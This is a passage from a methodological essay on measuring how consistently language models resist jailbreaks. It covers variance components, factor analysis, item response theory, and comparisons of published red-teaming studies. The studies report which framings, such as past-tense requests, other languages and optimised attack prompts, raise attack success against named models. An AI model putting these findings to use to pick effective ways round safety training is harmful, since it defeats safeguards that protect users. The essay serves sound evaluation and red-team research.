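In the second case, the average rates are 30 percent for model A, 25 for model B, 15 for direct requests and 40 for comic sketches, with an overall average of 27.5. If the effects of model and framing just added together, A's rate for comic sketches would be 30 + 40 − 27.5 = 42.5 percent. The actual rate is 50, so the interaction for that combination is 7.5 points.

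An interaction can leave the ranking unchanged. If A had gone from 10 to 20 percent and B from 20 to 60, the gap would have widened but A would still have been safer. Such an interaction can also appear on one scale but not another. The odds of failure are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing, and a framing that triples every model's odds raises a 5 percent rate to 14 percent and a 40 percent rate to 67 percent. That is an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. If a framing reverses the order of two models, the reversal remains under any such change of scale.

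Studies of how well safety generalises often blur this distinction. In *aiXamine* (2026), which compares models on many safety tests, xAI's Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories of one test and below 70 in three others. The paper measures generalisation by the spread of a model's scores across categories and the gap between its best and worst. Both numbers increase if some categories are harder for every model, even when the models rank the same in each category.

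### How well a set of cells ranks models

Suppose testers average each model's failure rate over nd domains and nf framings, using the same cells for every model. The main effects of domain and framing move all the averages equally, so they drop out when testers compare models. The generalizability coefficient is the share of the remaining variance that comes from general differences between models:

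coefficient = σ²m / (σ²m + σ²md/nd + σ²mf/nf + σ²res/(nd·nf))

Here σ²m is the variance between models, σ²md and σ²mf are the variances of the model-by-domain and model-by-framing interactions, and σ²res is the residual variance. The coefficient is roughly the expected correlation between these averages and those from a test of the same size with new domains and framings.

Take invented variances of 4 for models, 1 for model by domain, 6 for model by framing and 9 for the remainder:

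| Test | Cells | Calculation | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One domain, one framing | 1 | 4/(4 + 1 + 6 + 9) | .20 |
| Ten domains, one framing | 10 | 4/(4 + 0.1 + 6 + 0.9) | .36 |
| Two domains, five framings | 10 | 4/(4 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 0.9) | .61 |

The last two tests have the same number of cells, but using ten domains under one framing doesn't reduce the largest source of error, the model-by-framing variance of 6. Even with unlimited domains, the coefficient under one framing couldn't exceed 4/(4 + 6) = .40. If the model-by-framing variance were 1 and the model-by-domain variance were 6, ten domains under one framing would do better (.62) than two domains under five framings (.49). Testers therefore need some idea of which interaction is larger before they decide what to vary.

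The same variances predict how strongly failures in any two cells correlate across models. Two cells with different domains and framings share only the general part, so they correlate at 4/20 = .20. Cells that share only a domain correlate at 5/20 = .25, and cells that share only a framing correlate at 10/20 = .50.

This can mislead testers who use only one framing. If they averaged over ten domains using only comic sketches, then repeated the test with ten new domains and more comic sketches, the two sets of averages would correlate at (4 + 6)/(4 + 0.1 + 6 + 0.9) = .91. That figure is accurate for ranking models on comic sketches, but the coefficient for ranking them across framings is still .36. In the theory's terms, framing is a fixed facet in the first calculation, so the conclusion applies only to the framing tested, whereas the .36 comes from making framing a random facet, which allows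 the conclusion to cover other framings of the same sort.

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows the same problem with simulated data, in which three language models grade 120 written requests by learners of English. Repeated gradings by one model with one set of instructions had an agreement coefficient of .93. Counting other models and other wordings of the instructions as possible sources of error lowered the coefficient to .74. Grading five times instead of once raised it only to .78, whereas four gradings spread over two models and two wordings raised it to .88.

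Averaging reduces only the error from conditions that vary within the test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes this point about choices such as the scoring method. If one judge labels every response, adding prompts won't reduce the error from the choice of judge.

The coefficient applies only to ranking. A rule such as "release the model if it fails on fewer than 5 percent of attempts" depends on absolute rates, so the main effects of domain and framing also count as error. A test that ranks models fairly well can therefore be a poor basis for a release threshold. Kishore gives a version of the coefficient for such rules, called the dependability coefficient. If we add invented variances of 5 for domains and 20 for framings to the example, with no domain-by-framing interaction, the denominator for two domains under five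 framings grows from 6.6 to 6.6 + 5/2 + 20/5 = 13.1, and the coefficient drops from .61 to .31.

### What crossed studies have found

In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, Said and Sani (2025) tested 60 harmful requests based on Nigerian settings. They wrote each request in English and Hausa, using four framings: present tense, past tense, future tense and a mixture of past and future. Three models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) answered every version, giving 1,440 responses. The share of safe responses ranged from 8.3 percent for Gemini with past-tense requests in English to 76.7 percent for Claude with future-tense requests in Hausa. The average for each harm category was between 33.3 and 42.1 percent.

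Tense mattered far more than harm category, at least for these four categories. Averages by tense ran from 15.6 percent safe in the past tense to 57.2 percent in the future tense, a range of 42 points compared with 9 for harm category. The two ranges above don't by themselves show that framing matters more than domain, because the first compares single configurations that differ in model, language and tense, while the second compares averages over all three.

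The effect of tense was mostly a main effect. Moving from the present to the past tense cut the safe rate from 45.8 to 15.8 percent for GPT-5.1, from 30.0 to 12.5 for Gemini and from 44.2 to 18.3 for Claude. Language had almost no average effect but interacted clearly with the model. Hausa lowered GPT-5.1's safe rate by 14.6 points and raised Gemini's by 2.5 and Claude's by 7.5, so GPT-5.1 was the safest model in English and Claude was the safest in Hausa. Said and Sani conclude that safety is not a fixed property of a model. This is true of the absolute rates, but Gemini was the least safe of the three in every tense, so a buyer avoiding the weakest model would have made the same choice whichever tense was tested.

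In *Same Model, Different Weakness*, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026) tested four models that accept images as well as text: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. They presented each of 363 harmful scenarios with and without an image, in both English and Mexican Spanish. Nine native speakers per language rated the responses on a five-level harm scale, giving 52,272 ratings. Any rating above the lowest level counted as a successful attack.

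The prompts' effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation stronger than average had nearly six times the odds of succeeding. The four models' estimated effects had a standard deviation of about 1.2 on the same scale, so prompts contributed roughly twice as much variance as models.

Ford and colleagues' statistical model gives each prompt one level of strength that applies to all four language models, so the 1.74 describes a main effect. It could be just as large if every prompt ranked the models identically, and therefore isn't evidence against a general trait. Such evidence would be particular prompts favouring particular models, and the analysis doesn't estimate how far that happens.

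The overall ranking was fairly stable. Attacks succeeded 11.3 percent of the time against Claude, 14.7 against GPT-5, 33.4 against Qwen Omni and 41.2 against Pixtral. The previous generation of models from the same four developers ranked in the same order on the same scenarios in English. In Spanish, the two most susceptible models changed places. Pixtral's rate fell from 50.5 percent in English to 32.0 in Spanish, while Qwen Omni's rose from 31.2 to 35.6. Different people rated the two languages. A more lenient Spanish panel could explain lower rates in general, but not the increase in Qwen Omni's rate.

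Ford and colleagues also found that role-play was less effective in Spanish, while harmful images were more effective. These interactions between attack type and language matter for estimating how dangerous an attack is, but because they are averaged over the models, they don't show whether the models' ranking changes.

Two other studies cross more framings with more models. *IndicSafeEval* (Mondal, Mamta and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 300 requests from ten harm domains, using four Indian languages and six persuasive framings, such as appeals to authority or to logic. Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat was the least vulnerable under all six framings, with attack success rates of 31 to 48 percent against 57 to 82 percent for the others. But its rate was 23 percent in Punjabi and 68 percent in Hindi, where it was almost the same as the next model's. Mondal and colleagues suggest that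 low rates in some languages reflect poor command of the language rather than better safety.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, compared six models on plain requests and under two attacks, one using formal logic and the other an optimised prompt. On 200 plain requests in English, Qwen2.5-14B was the safest model, with 2.0 percent unsafe responses, but under the optimised prompt it was the least safe, with 99.5 percent. Llama-3.1-70B went from least safe on plain requests (13.5 percent) to third safest under the optimised prompt (47.5 percent). The correlation between the models' safety rankings on plain requests and under the optimised prompt was about −.17.

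A simple analysis of variance on the published rates makes the four studies easier to compare. The shares below are percentages of the variation among those rates. The last column also includes sampling noise.

| Study | Situations compared | Models | Model | Situation | Model × situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Said and Sani | Four tenses | 3 | 13 | 84 | 3 |
| Said and Sani | English, Hausa | 3 | 62 | 1 | 37 |
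| Ford and colleagues | English, Spanish | 4 | 86 | 4 | 10 |
| Mondal and colleagues | Six persuasive framings | 5 | 89 | 9 | 3 |
| Mondal and colleagues | Four Indian languages | 5 | 72 | 9 | 19 |
| Atil and colleagues | Plain requests, two attacks (English) | 6 | 31 | 44 | 25 |

The interaction between model and framing was small when the framings were similar, such as different tenses or styles of persuasion. It was much larger when they had little in common, as in the study by Atil and colleagues. Changing the language also tended to reorder models more than changing the tense or persuasive style did. "Framing" is therefore too broad a category to have a single interaction variance, and susceptibility will probably appear more general in a study that samples only similar framings than in one that samples varied framings.

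The shares also depend on which models a study includes. Leaving Nanda out of the comparison of six persuasive framings cuts the model share from 89 to 31 percent and raises the framing share from 9 to 59 percent. Adding one unusually resistant model can make susceptibility look like a strong general trait.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, tested eight open-weight systems with eleven attacks across eleven harm domains. Attacks raised the average rate of unsafe responses from 11.1 to 18.7 percent, but the effect again differed between models. The rate rose by about 21 points on average for the three smaller systems, which leaves an average change of roughly zero for the five larger ones. Three of those five gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. Maple and colleagues caution that the systems may have been reacting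 to the style of the attacks, or failing to understand them, rather than resisting them because of better safety training.

There is less evidence on whether the ranking of models changes with harm domain. In Said and Sani's study, Gemini was the least safe in all four categories, while GPT-5.1 and Claude tied on financial crime and were 10 points apart on violence. Mondal and colleagues found success rates of 39 to 50 percent for hate speech and 65 to 82 percent for government decision-making, depending on the language, but these figures average over models, so they show only the overall effect of domain. Maple and colleagues found that domains with few unsafe responses to plain requests, such as indiscriminate weapons, produced them more often under attack. Low rates of unsafe responses to plain requests about weapons are therefore weak evidence of low rates under attack, even if the ranking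 of models stays the same.

### What three or four models cannot establish

These studies have thousands of responses but very few models, and the variance between models is the numerator of the coefficient. Researchers estimate it by subtraction. They take the variance of the models' averages, multiply it by the number of cells to get a "mean square" for models (MSm), and then remove the contribution of interactions and noise:

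σ²m = (MSm − MSmd − MSmf + MSres) / (nd·nf)

With two domains, five framings and the invented variances of 4, 1, 6 and 9, the expected mean squares are 66 for models, 14 for model by domain, 21 for model by framing and 9 for the remainder. The estimated model variance is then (66 − 14 − 21 + 9)/10 = 4, which matches the invented value.

If a study with four models found exactly these values, the 95 percent confidence interval for the models' mean square would run from 21 to 918, even if the other three mean squares were known perfectly and the models' averages followed a normal distribution. The variance between models could then be anything from zero to 89. The coefficient could be anything from zero, which would make the test useless for ranking models, to .97, which would make its ranking almost perfect. With forty models, the interval for the coefficient would be .41 to .76.

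Real studies have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a full generalizability analysis of five models across four benchmarks and four scaffolds. The benchmarks cover bias, truthfulness, flattery and excessive refusal, not jailbreaks. The generalizability coefficient was .25, with an interval from 0 to .88. It rose to .58 without the flattery benchmark and to .37 in an analysis that added a sixth model with incomplete data. The interaction between model and benchmark made up about 59 percent of the estimated variance, so the projected coefficient for twelve benchmarks and eight scaffolds was still only .51. With so few models, that projection is hardly more certain than the original estimate of .25.

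The same uncertainty affects Ford and colleagues' comparison of prompts and models. Under the same normal assumption, the standard deviation of 1.2 across four models has an interval from about 0.7 to 4.4, which includes the standard deviation of 1.74 for prompts. Prompts varied more than the four models tested, but models in general might vary more than prompts. The correlation of .82 between English and Spanish success rates across the four models is also uncertain, with an interval from −.67 to more than .99.

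A small sample of models can still establish that a particular reversal happened. Hundreds of scenarios support the finding that Pixtral was weaker than Qwen Omni in English and slightly stronger in Spanish, and one well-supported reversal is enough to rule out a ranking that holds everywhere. But the sample can't show how common such reversals are among other models. That may not matter to a buyer choosing between these two, who can treat them as fixed and compare their rates in the language customers will use.

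## Testing whether one factor is enough

Splitting the variance shows how much the ranking of models changes between harm domains, but not whether some domains are more closely related than others. Suppose the testers of the spoiler models ask about six subjects, three kinds of story (novels, films, television series) and three sports (football, tennis, cycling). If failure rates for every pair of subjects correlate at .48 across models, one general weakness could explain all the correlations. If they correlate at .6 within stories and within sports but at .4 between the two groups, the average is still .48 and the variance components are the same, but a model's failure rate on stories predicts its failure rate on sports less well than in the first case.

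Factor analysis models the correlations among many scores using a few underlying dimensions, called factors. A score's loading is the strength of its relationship with a factor. With a single factor, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings, so six scores that each load at .775 all correlate with one another at about .6.

### From correlations to eigenvalues

The analysis starts from the correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of scores, with ones on the diagonal. If each score is scaled to have a variance of 1, the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is the largest variance across models that a weighted sum of the scores can have when the squared weights add up to 1. Each later eigenvalue is the largest variance of any such sum that is uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Six scores have six eigenvalues, which add up to 6.

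If all six subjects correlate at .6, the sum that varies most gives them equal weights. Its variance is the total of the 36 entries in the matrix divided by 6:

(6 + 30 × .6)/6 = 4.0

The other five eigenvalues are .4 each. Now suppose the stories and the sports form two groups of three, with correlations of .6 within each group and .4 between them. The largest eigenvalue is the variance of the equally weighted sum, (6 + 12 × .6 + 18 × .4)/6 = 3.4. The second is the variance when the stories are added and the sports subtracted, (6 + 12 × .6 − 18 × .4)/6 = 1.0. The remaining four are .4 each.

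Under a common rule, one factor is enough if the largest eigenvalue is more than three times the next. Zhang and colleagues used this rule in their language study to decide whether to fit a one-factor model. The ratio is 10 when all pairs correlate equally, but it is still 3.4 in the example with two groups, so that example also passes as having one factor.

The separation it misses is large. Dividing the correlation between groups (.4) by the correlation within them (.6) removes what is specific to single subjects, and gives a correlation of .67 between a model's general standing on stories and its general standing on sports. Either standing leaves 56 percent of the variance in the other unexplained. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second also rises as testers add similar subjects. With nine kinds of story and nine sports at the same correlations, the first two eigenvalues are 9.4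 and 2.2, a ratio of 4.3, although the two groups are no more closely related than before.

### Other ways to count factors

The Kaiser criterion keeps every factor whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. It also keeps only one factor in the two-group example, because the next eigenvalue is exactly 1.0. With random numbers it keeps too many, because the eigenvalues of six scores add up to 6, so at least one must exceed 1 unless they all equal 1. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applied the criterion to five capability benchmarks and 19 models, and only one component passed. That component explained 90 percent of the variance, which is better evidence of a strong common dimension than passing the criterion.

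Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, accounts for chance. Researchers generate many random datasets with the same numbers of models and scores, and keep a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than, say, 95 percent of the random eigenvalues of the same rank. This test can miss a second factor when the first is strong, because a strong general factor takes up most of the total of 6 and leaves little for the rest, while random data contain no general factor. In the two-group example, the second eigenvalue of 1.0 would usually fail, because the second-largest of six random eigenvalues is typically above 1. A fairer comparison is with data simulated from a single factor. If one factor produced correlations of .48 throughout, the five smaller eigenvalues would each be .52, apart from sampling error, and 1.0 would stand out in a large enough sample.

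One variant first removes the variance unique to each score, which changes the example's eigenvalues to 3.0, .6 and four zeros. The choice of variant can change the number of factors kept. For the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, one version of parallel analysis kept two factors and another kept three. A version applied to thousands of individual prompts suggested as many as 22. They treat that number only as an upper bound, because the method overcounts when there are far fewer models than prompts. Slocum notes in *Assessing unidimensionality of psychological scales* that no set of rules for this decision is universally accepted.

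### Measuring how badly one factor fits

According to *unidim*, a paper on an index of how well a single factor describes a test, the useful question is how well a one-factor model fits, since no realistic test is perfectly one-dimensional. Two widely used measures of fit are the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) and the comparative fit index (CFI). Leaving out corrections for sampling error, they are

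RMSEA = √(F/df)  and  CFI = 1 − F/F₀

F measures the gap between the observed correlations and those the model implies, and is zero if they match exactly. F₀ measures this gap for a model in which the scores are uncorrelated. The degrees of freedom (df) are the number of correlations minus the number of loadings, here 15 − 6 = 9. By convention, RMSEA should be below .06 and CFI above .95.

In the two-group example, the best single factor implies a correlation of .48 for every pair. F is then .396 and F₀ is 2.441, which gives an RMSEA of .21 and a CFI of .84. By both measures, one factor is not enough, although it passed the eigenvalue ratio test.

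| Check | All pairs at .6 | .6 within groups, .4 between |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio of the two largest eigenvalues | 10 | 3.4 |
| Number of eigenvalues above 1 | 1 | 1 |
| RMSEA of a one-factor model | 0 | .21 |
| CFI of a one-factor model | 1 | .84 |

These measures are imprecise in small samples. Under the usual approximation, even if a one-factor model were exactly right for six scores, the estimated RMSEA would exceed the .06 cutoff in about 39 percent of samples of sixteen models and in 15 percent of samples of 134. An RMSEA above .06 in a sample of sixteen models is therefore weak evidence of further factors.

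If one factor fits badly, researchers can look for more in two ways. One is to fit an exploratory model, which estimates a loading for every score on every factor. Its solution is never unique. In the example, a story factor and a sports factor that correlate at .67 fit the data perfectly, but so do a factor common to all six subjects and a second factor that contrasts stories with sports. Calling one of these factors "the general factor" is therefore partly the researcher's decision.

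A confirmatory model states in advance which scores load on which factor. With a crossed dataset, testers could compare a model that groups scores by harm domain with one that groups them by framing. However, a good fit doesn't guarantee that the grouping is right. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared six factor structures on the responses of more than 4,000 language models to six capability benchmarks. They then assigned the questions to benchmarks at random and fitted the structures again. The more flexible structures could still fit well, so their good fit to the real benchmarks had depended little on how the questions were grouped.

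### Item response theory

So far the scores have been averages over many prompts. With single responses, differing failure rates limit the correlations, so prompts that nearly all models pass can seem to form a factor of their own when they differ from the others only in difficulty. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating difficulty separately. Its two-parameter model is

P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

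Here θ is the model's safety ability, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the prompt's difficulty gives a safe response half the time. Suppose a request for the football score in Portuguese has a difficulty of 0. With a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 1 keeps the secret 73 percent of the time, and a model with an ability of −1 keeps it 27 percent of the time. With a discrimination of 3, the figures are 95 and 5 percent. Discrimination is IRT's counterpart of a loading, and responses to a prompt with a discrimination of zero give no information about θ.

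A simpler version gives all prompts the same discrimination. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected it because discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark. A more complicated version adds a floor below which the probability of a safe response can't fall. By one standard criterion, the floor helped on only one of their eight benchmarks, perhaps because a lenient judge there passes some unsafe responses from even the weakest models.

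Two numbers per prompt are already a lot to estimate from so few models. If a prompt separates the tested models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves, used one half to pick the 25 most discriminating prompts of AdvBench (a set of harmful requests), and estimated those prompts' discrimination again with the other half. It was only 28 percent as high. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised this to 68 percent.

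The multidimensional form gives each model several abilities. With two, it is

P(safe) = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d)

where d sets the overall difficulty. Let θ₁ be a model's ability to keep sports secrets and θ₂ its ability to keep secrets in Portuguese, and take a prompt with a₁ = a₂ = 1 and d = 1. A model with abilities of 2 and 0 gives a safe response 73 percent of the time, and so does a model with 0 and 2. The formula lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in the other. That may be wrong for jailbreaks, where a single weakness could be enough to make a model fail.

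If one ability is enough, the residuals (the responses minus the statistical model's predictions) should be uncorrelated from prompt to prompt. Yen's Q₃ is the correlation between two prompts' residuals, and values above .2 are the usual warning sign. Zhang and colleagues found an average of only .027 between prompts in the same harm category. But by the Spearman–Brown formula, an average of twenty residuals that correlate at .027 has a reliability of .36, so a harm category could have a noticeable weakness of its own even though hardly any pair of prompts shows it.

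### Predicting responses the analysis has not used

Adding factors always improves the fit to the data used to estimate them. Criteria such as AIC and BIC therefore penalise each estimated quantity, but by different amounts. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed individual prompts, the model with four factors, the most they tried, had the best AIC, while the model with two had the best BIC.

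A more direct check is to hide some responses, fit the factor model to the rest and predict the hidden ones. A common score is log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the factor model gave to what happened. If it gives a safe response a probability of 80 percent, the score for that response is 0.22 if the response is safe and 1.61 if it isn't. If one factor is enough, adding others should not lower the log-loss on hidden responses.

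A model with several factors should also be compared with a strong one-factor model. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) fitted several one-factor models to a benchmark of harmful requests. Their log-loss on hidden responses ranged from .322 to .470, depending on the form of the IRT curve. Comparing a model with several factors only with the worst of these would have exaggerated the need for extra factors.

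The factor structure that best fits the data can be much worse than others at predicting hidden data. Among Hardy and colleagues' six structures, the most flexible had the best fit by RMSEA (.04). But in hidden data, it ranked a random correct response above a random incorrect one only 77 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a single general factor and 95 percent for a less flexible structure with both general and narrow factors.

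How hard the test is also depends on which responses the researchers hide. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the responses at random, so the analysis still included every model's responses to most kinds of prompt. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues hid entire models. A red team deciding which cells to skip needs a harder test that hides every response from a cell or framing. Zhang and colleagues came close by hiding a whole language, and their success at ranking safe responses above unsafe ones fell from 94 to 87.5 percent. Part of that remaining success comes from knowing which prompts are difficult, which would help even if the models' weaknesses were unrelated.

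### General and narrow factors together

A general weakness and narrower ones can exist at once. *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations* (Dunn and McCray, 2020) describes three ways to represent this, using language exams that report an overall score and separate scores for skills such as reading and listening.

A correlated-factor model has only narrow factors, which can correlate. For the six subjects, it has a story factor and a sports factor, and their correlation of .67 is the only sign of anything general.

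A higher-order model explains that correlation with a general factor that affects the story and sports factors, which in turn affect the scores. If both narrow factors depend equally on the general factor, each loads on it at √.67 = .82.

A bifactor model connects the general factor directly to every score and adds narrow factors that are uncorrelated with it and with each other. Each subject then loads at √.4 = .63 on the general factor and at √.2 = .45 on its group's factor. Two subjects in the same group correlate at .4 + .2 = .6, and two in different groups at .4.

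All three reproduce the example exactly. The bifactor version is the easiest to read because it divides each subject's variance into 40 percent general, 20 percent shared within the group and 40 percent specific to that subject. When all six subjects are averaged, the general share of the variance rises to 71 percent (14.4/20.4).

With real data, the bifactor model usually fits best, partly because it is more flexible. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects a score only through the factor for that score's group, so all scores in a group must have the same ratio of general to narrow influence. The bifactor model drops that restriction, so it can never fit worse before any penalty for complexity. In a simulation described in *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model*, a higher-order model had produced the data, but the bifactor model still did better on the fit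 measures in 64 to 72 percent of samples of 200 cases. Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?*, found no bias in the measures and blamed researchers for using measures of approximate fit to choose between models. For a red team, the sizes of the general and narrow parts matter more than which model fits slightly better.

### What else can produce a general factor

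A general factor summarises correlations, which can have causes other than a common mechanism inside the models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier study of capability benchmarks in which one factor loaded on every benchmark and accounted for 65.6 percent of the variance. The researchers called it "Artificial General Ability", but the name is not evidence of what causes it.

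Kan and colleagues show that separate abilities that strengthen one another can produce a general factor without any common cause. For example, a growing vocabulary helps a child solve reasoning puzzles, and practice at reasoning helps the child learn new words. They compare the resulting factor to general health, which is a useful summary of many symptoms but doesn't cause them. A general factor in jailbreak susceptibility could arise in a similar way if training a model to refuse requests framed as fiction also improved its refusals in other languages.

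Including related models in the sample can also produce a general factor. Many of the entries that Hardy and colleagues analysed were modified copies of a few base models. Strauss and Preacher, in *Single-level bifactor models as implicit multilevel factor models without a bifactor structure*, examine how ignoring such clusters may contribute to the frequent preference for bifactor models. Suppose half of the variance in scores on every subject lies between developers, and developers that do well on one subject do well on all. The subjects will then correlate at .5 in the whole sample, even if they are unrelated among each developer's own models. Shared training data could produce this pattern. The general factor would then help a buyer choose between developers, but not between models from the same developer.

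A few extreme models can also make one factor fit well. For example, 38 of forty models might have unrelated failure rates on the six subjects. The other two had almost no safety training, and their failure rate on every subject is five standard deviations above the mean, with both the mean and the standard deviation taken from the 38. Across all forty models, failure rates on any two subjects then correlate at about .54. The two largest eigenvalues are 3.7 and .46, a ratio of 8, and one factor fits the correlations almost perfectly. Without the two extreme models, the correlations are zero.

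A judge's consistent bias about each model can also create a general factor, as in the earlier example with a correlation of .33. A general reluctance to answer anything can do the same, and testers can detect it by adding harmless requests in the same framings. Testers can't distinguish these explanations with any of the fit measures, so they still need the earlier checks on judges, model families and unusual models.

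### Predictions to make before seeing the results

A researcher who chooses among this many criteria after seeing the results can support almost any conclusion, so it is better to state beforehand what would count as a general trait, separate traits or a mixture. The correlation below is between models' standings in two groups of cells, such as stories and sports or two kinds of framing, after correction for noise.

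| Evidence | General trait | Mixture | Separate traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between groups of cells | Above .9 | .3 to .9 | Below .3 |
| Predictions for cells left out of the analysis | Narrow factors add almost nothing to a general one | General and narrow factors both help | A general factor adds almost nothing to narrow ones |
| Repeat without extreme models or close relatives, and with another judge | Correlations stay above .9 | Correlations fall but stay well above zero | Correlations stay near zero |

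The cutoffs are a matter of judgement. At a correlation of .9, results from one group leave 19 percent of the variance in the other unexplained, which may be acceptable for film endings but not for weapons. At .3, they leave 91 percent unexplained.

The correlation of .67 in the two-group example falls in the range for a mixture. With forty unrelated models, its 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .45 to .81, entirely within that range. With sixteen, the interval would run from about .26 to .87, so separate traits would remain possible.

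## One factor, three factors or more: the studies compared

Three studies published between May and October 2026 applied these methods to large collections of safety tests. Zhang and colleagues concluded that safety is mainly one-dimensional. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues settled on three factors. Stewart and colleagues concluded that one factor is too few but did not settle on a number. The studies used different prompts, models, judges and criteria, so their conclusions may conflict less than they appear to.

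| | Zhang and colleagues | Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Stewart and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 315 requests in ten languages | 5,067 from eight benchmarks | 398 from one benchmark |
| Models in the factor analysis | 16, as 61 configurations | 134 | 81 |
| Judge | One model for everything | A different one for most benchmarks | The same two models for everything |
| Main criterion | Ratio of the two largest eigenvalues | CFI and parallel analysis | Log-loss on hidden responses |
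| Conclusion | One dimension | Three factors, at least two of them robust | More than one dimension |

### One factor across 18 harm categories

The language study by Zhang and colleagues mainly uses the MultiJail dataset, whose requests cover 18 harm categories such as theft, weapons and self-harm. Most of the requests are plain questions, so the subject and language vary but the framing hardly does. The largest eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second largest, well above the threshold of 3. Zhang and colleagues infer that models refuse requests for different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism.

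A ratio of 7.37 is less conclusive than it looks. Suppose the prompts form two equally large groups, each with its own factor, and the two factors correlate at φ. If all prompts load equally on their group's factor and there are many prompts in each group, the ratio of the two largest eigenvalues approaches

(1 + φ)/(1 − φ)

This equals 7.37 when φ is .76. The MultiJail result is therefore what one would expect from either a single factor with some noise or two narrower factors that correlate at .76. With two factors, a model's standing on one would leave 42 percent of the variance in the other unexplained.

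On a second dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.31, and Zhang and colleagues call the case for one dimension borderline. By the same formula, a ratio of 3.31 corresponds to two factors that correlate at .54. But Zhang and colleagues collected only one response per prompt for XSafety, compared with ten for MultiJail, and their simulation showed how much a single response per prompt can hide a general factor. The lower ratio may therefore come from noise. Collecting ten responses per prompt for XSafety would test this.

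The paper's appendix on dimensionality also addresses the concern that models might seem to share one factor only because they refuse nearly everything. In one of its two checks, the residual correlation between prompts in the same harm category is small (.027), barely above the .004 for prompts in different categories.

The other check is Kendall's W, which measures agreement among several rankings and runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Ranking the 18 categories separately for each of the 61 configurations, by how often it responded safely, gives a W of .465, equivalent to an average rank correlation of .46 between two configurations. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that the models don't all refuse in the same way. But it also counts somewhat against a single factor. If one factor explained all the differences between configurations and all prompts discriminated equally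 well, every configuration would do worst on the same categories, apart from noise. Requests for personal information were almost always the safest category, but the ranks of fraud and bullying varied widely. Noise probably accounts for some of this variation, because the categories' safe rates lie close together, between 87 and 98 percent.

A few extreme models can also produce a large first eigenvalue by themselves, as in the earlier example with two models that had almost no safety training. In Zhang and colleagues' data, failure rates ran from 2.3 to 28.1 percent, but no configuration outside xAI's Grok family exceeded 11.8 percent. Two Grok models that answer without a separate reasoning step account for eight of the 61 configurations, and these eight failed on 35.4 percent of English prompts. Zhang and colleagues repeated their analysis with one configuration per model, but they compared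 ability estimates and language effects, not eigenvalues. Recomputing the eigenvalue ratio without Grok would be an easy way to check whether these models explain its size.

### Three factors across eight benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark separately, then factor-analysed the table of 134 models by eight abilities. One factor explained 47 percent of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of .32 (the usual limit is .06). Two factors explained 69 percent, with a CFI of .88. Three explained 77 percent and raised the CFI to .97, above the usual standard of .95, although the RMSEA was too high with any number of factors.

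They checked this by fitting multidimensional IRT models directly to the individual prompts and predicting the responses of held-out models. Adding a second dimension improved the predictions most. A third added about half as much improvement, and a fourth about a sixth. They treat the finding of at least two dimensions as robust and the third as less certain.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Judge | Factor |
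|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in altered styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
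| TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | String match | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health questions | String match | Contextual harm |

Refusal strictness correlates at .65 with contextual harm and at .01 with truthfulness. But AHB and TruthfulQA, which belong to the two nearly uncorrelated factors, correlate at −.56, so models that resist AHB's changes of style tend to do worse on TruthfulQA.

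Capability tests correlate with one another much more strongly than safety benchmarks do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variance across ten capability benchmarks and 156 models. But the gap between 75 and 47 percent is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because the eight safety benchmarks include one on truthfulness, which nobody would expect to measure the same thing as resistance to harmful requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also report that abilities on five harm benchmarks correlate at .57 on average. If every pair correlated at that level, one factor would explain 57 percent of their variance.

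### Strictness and over-refusal

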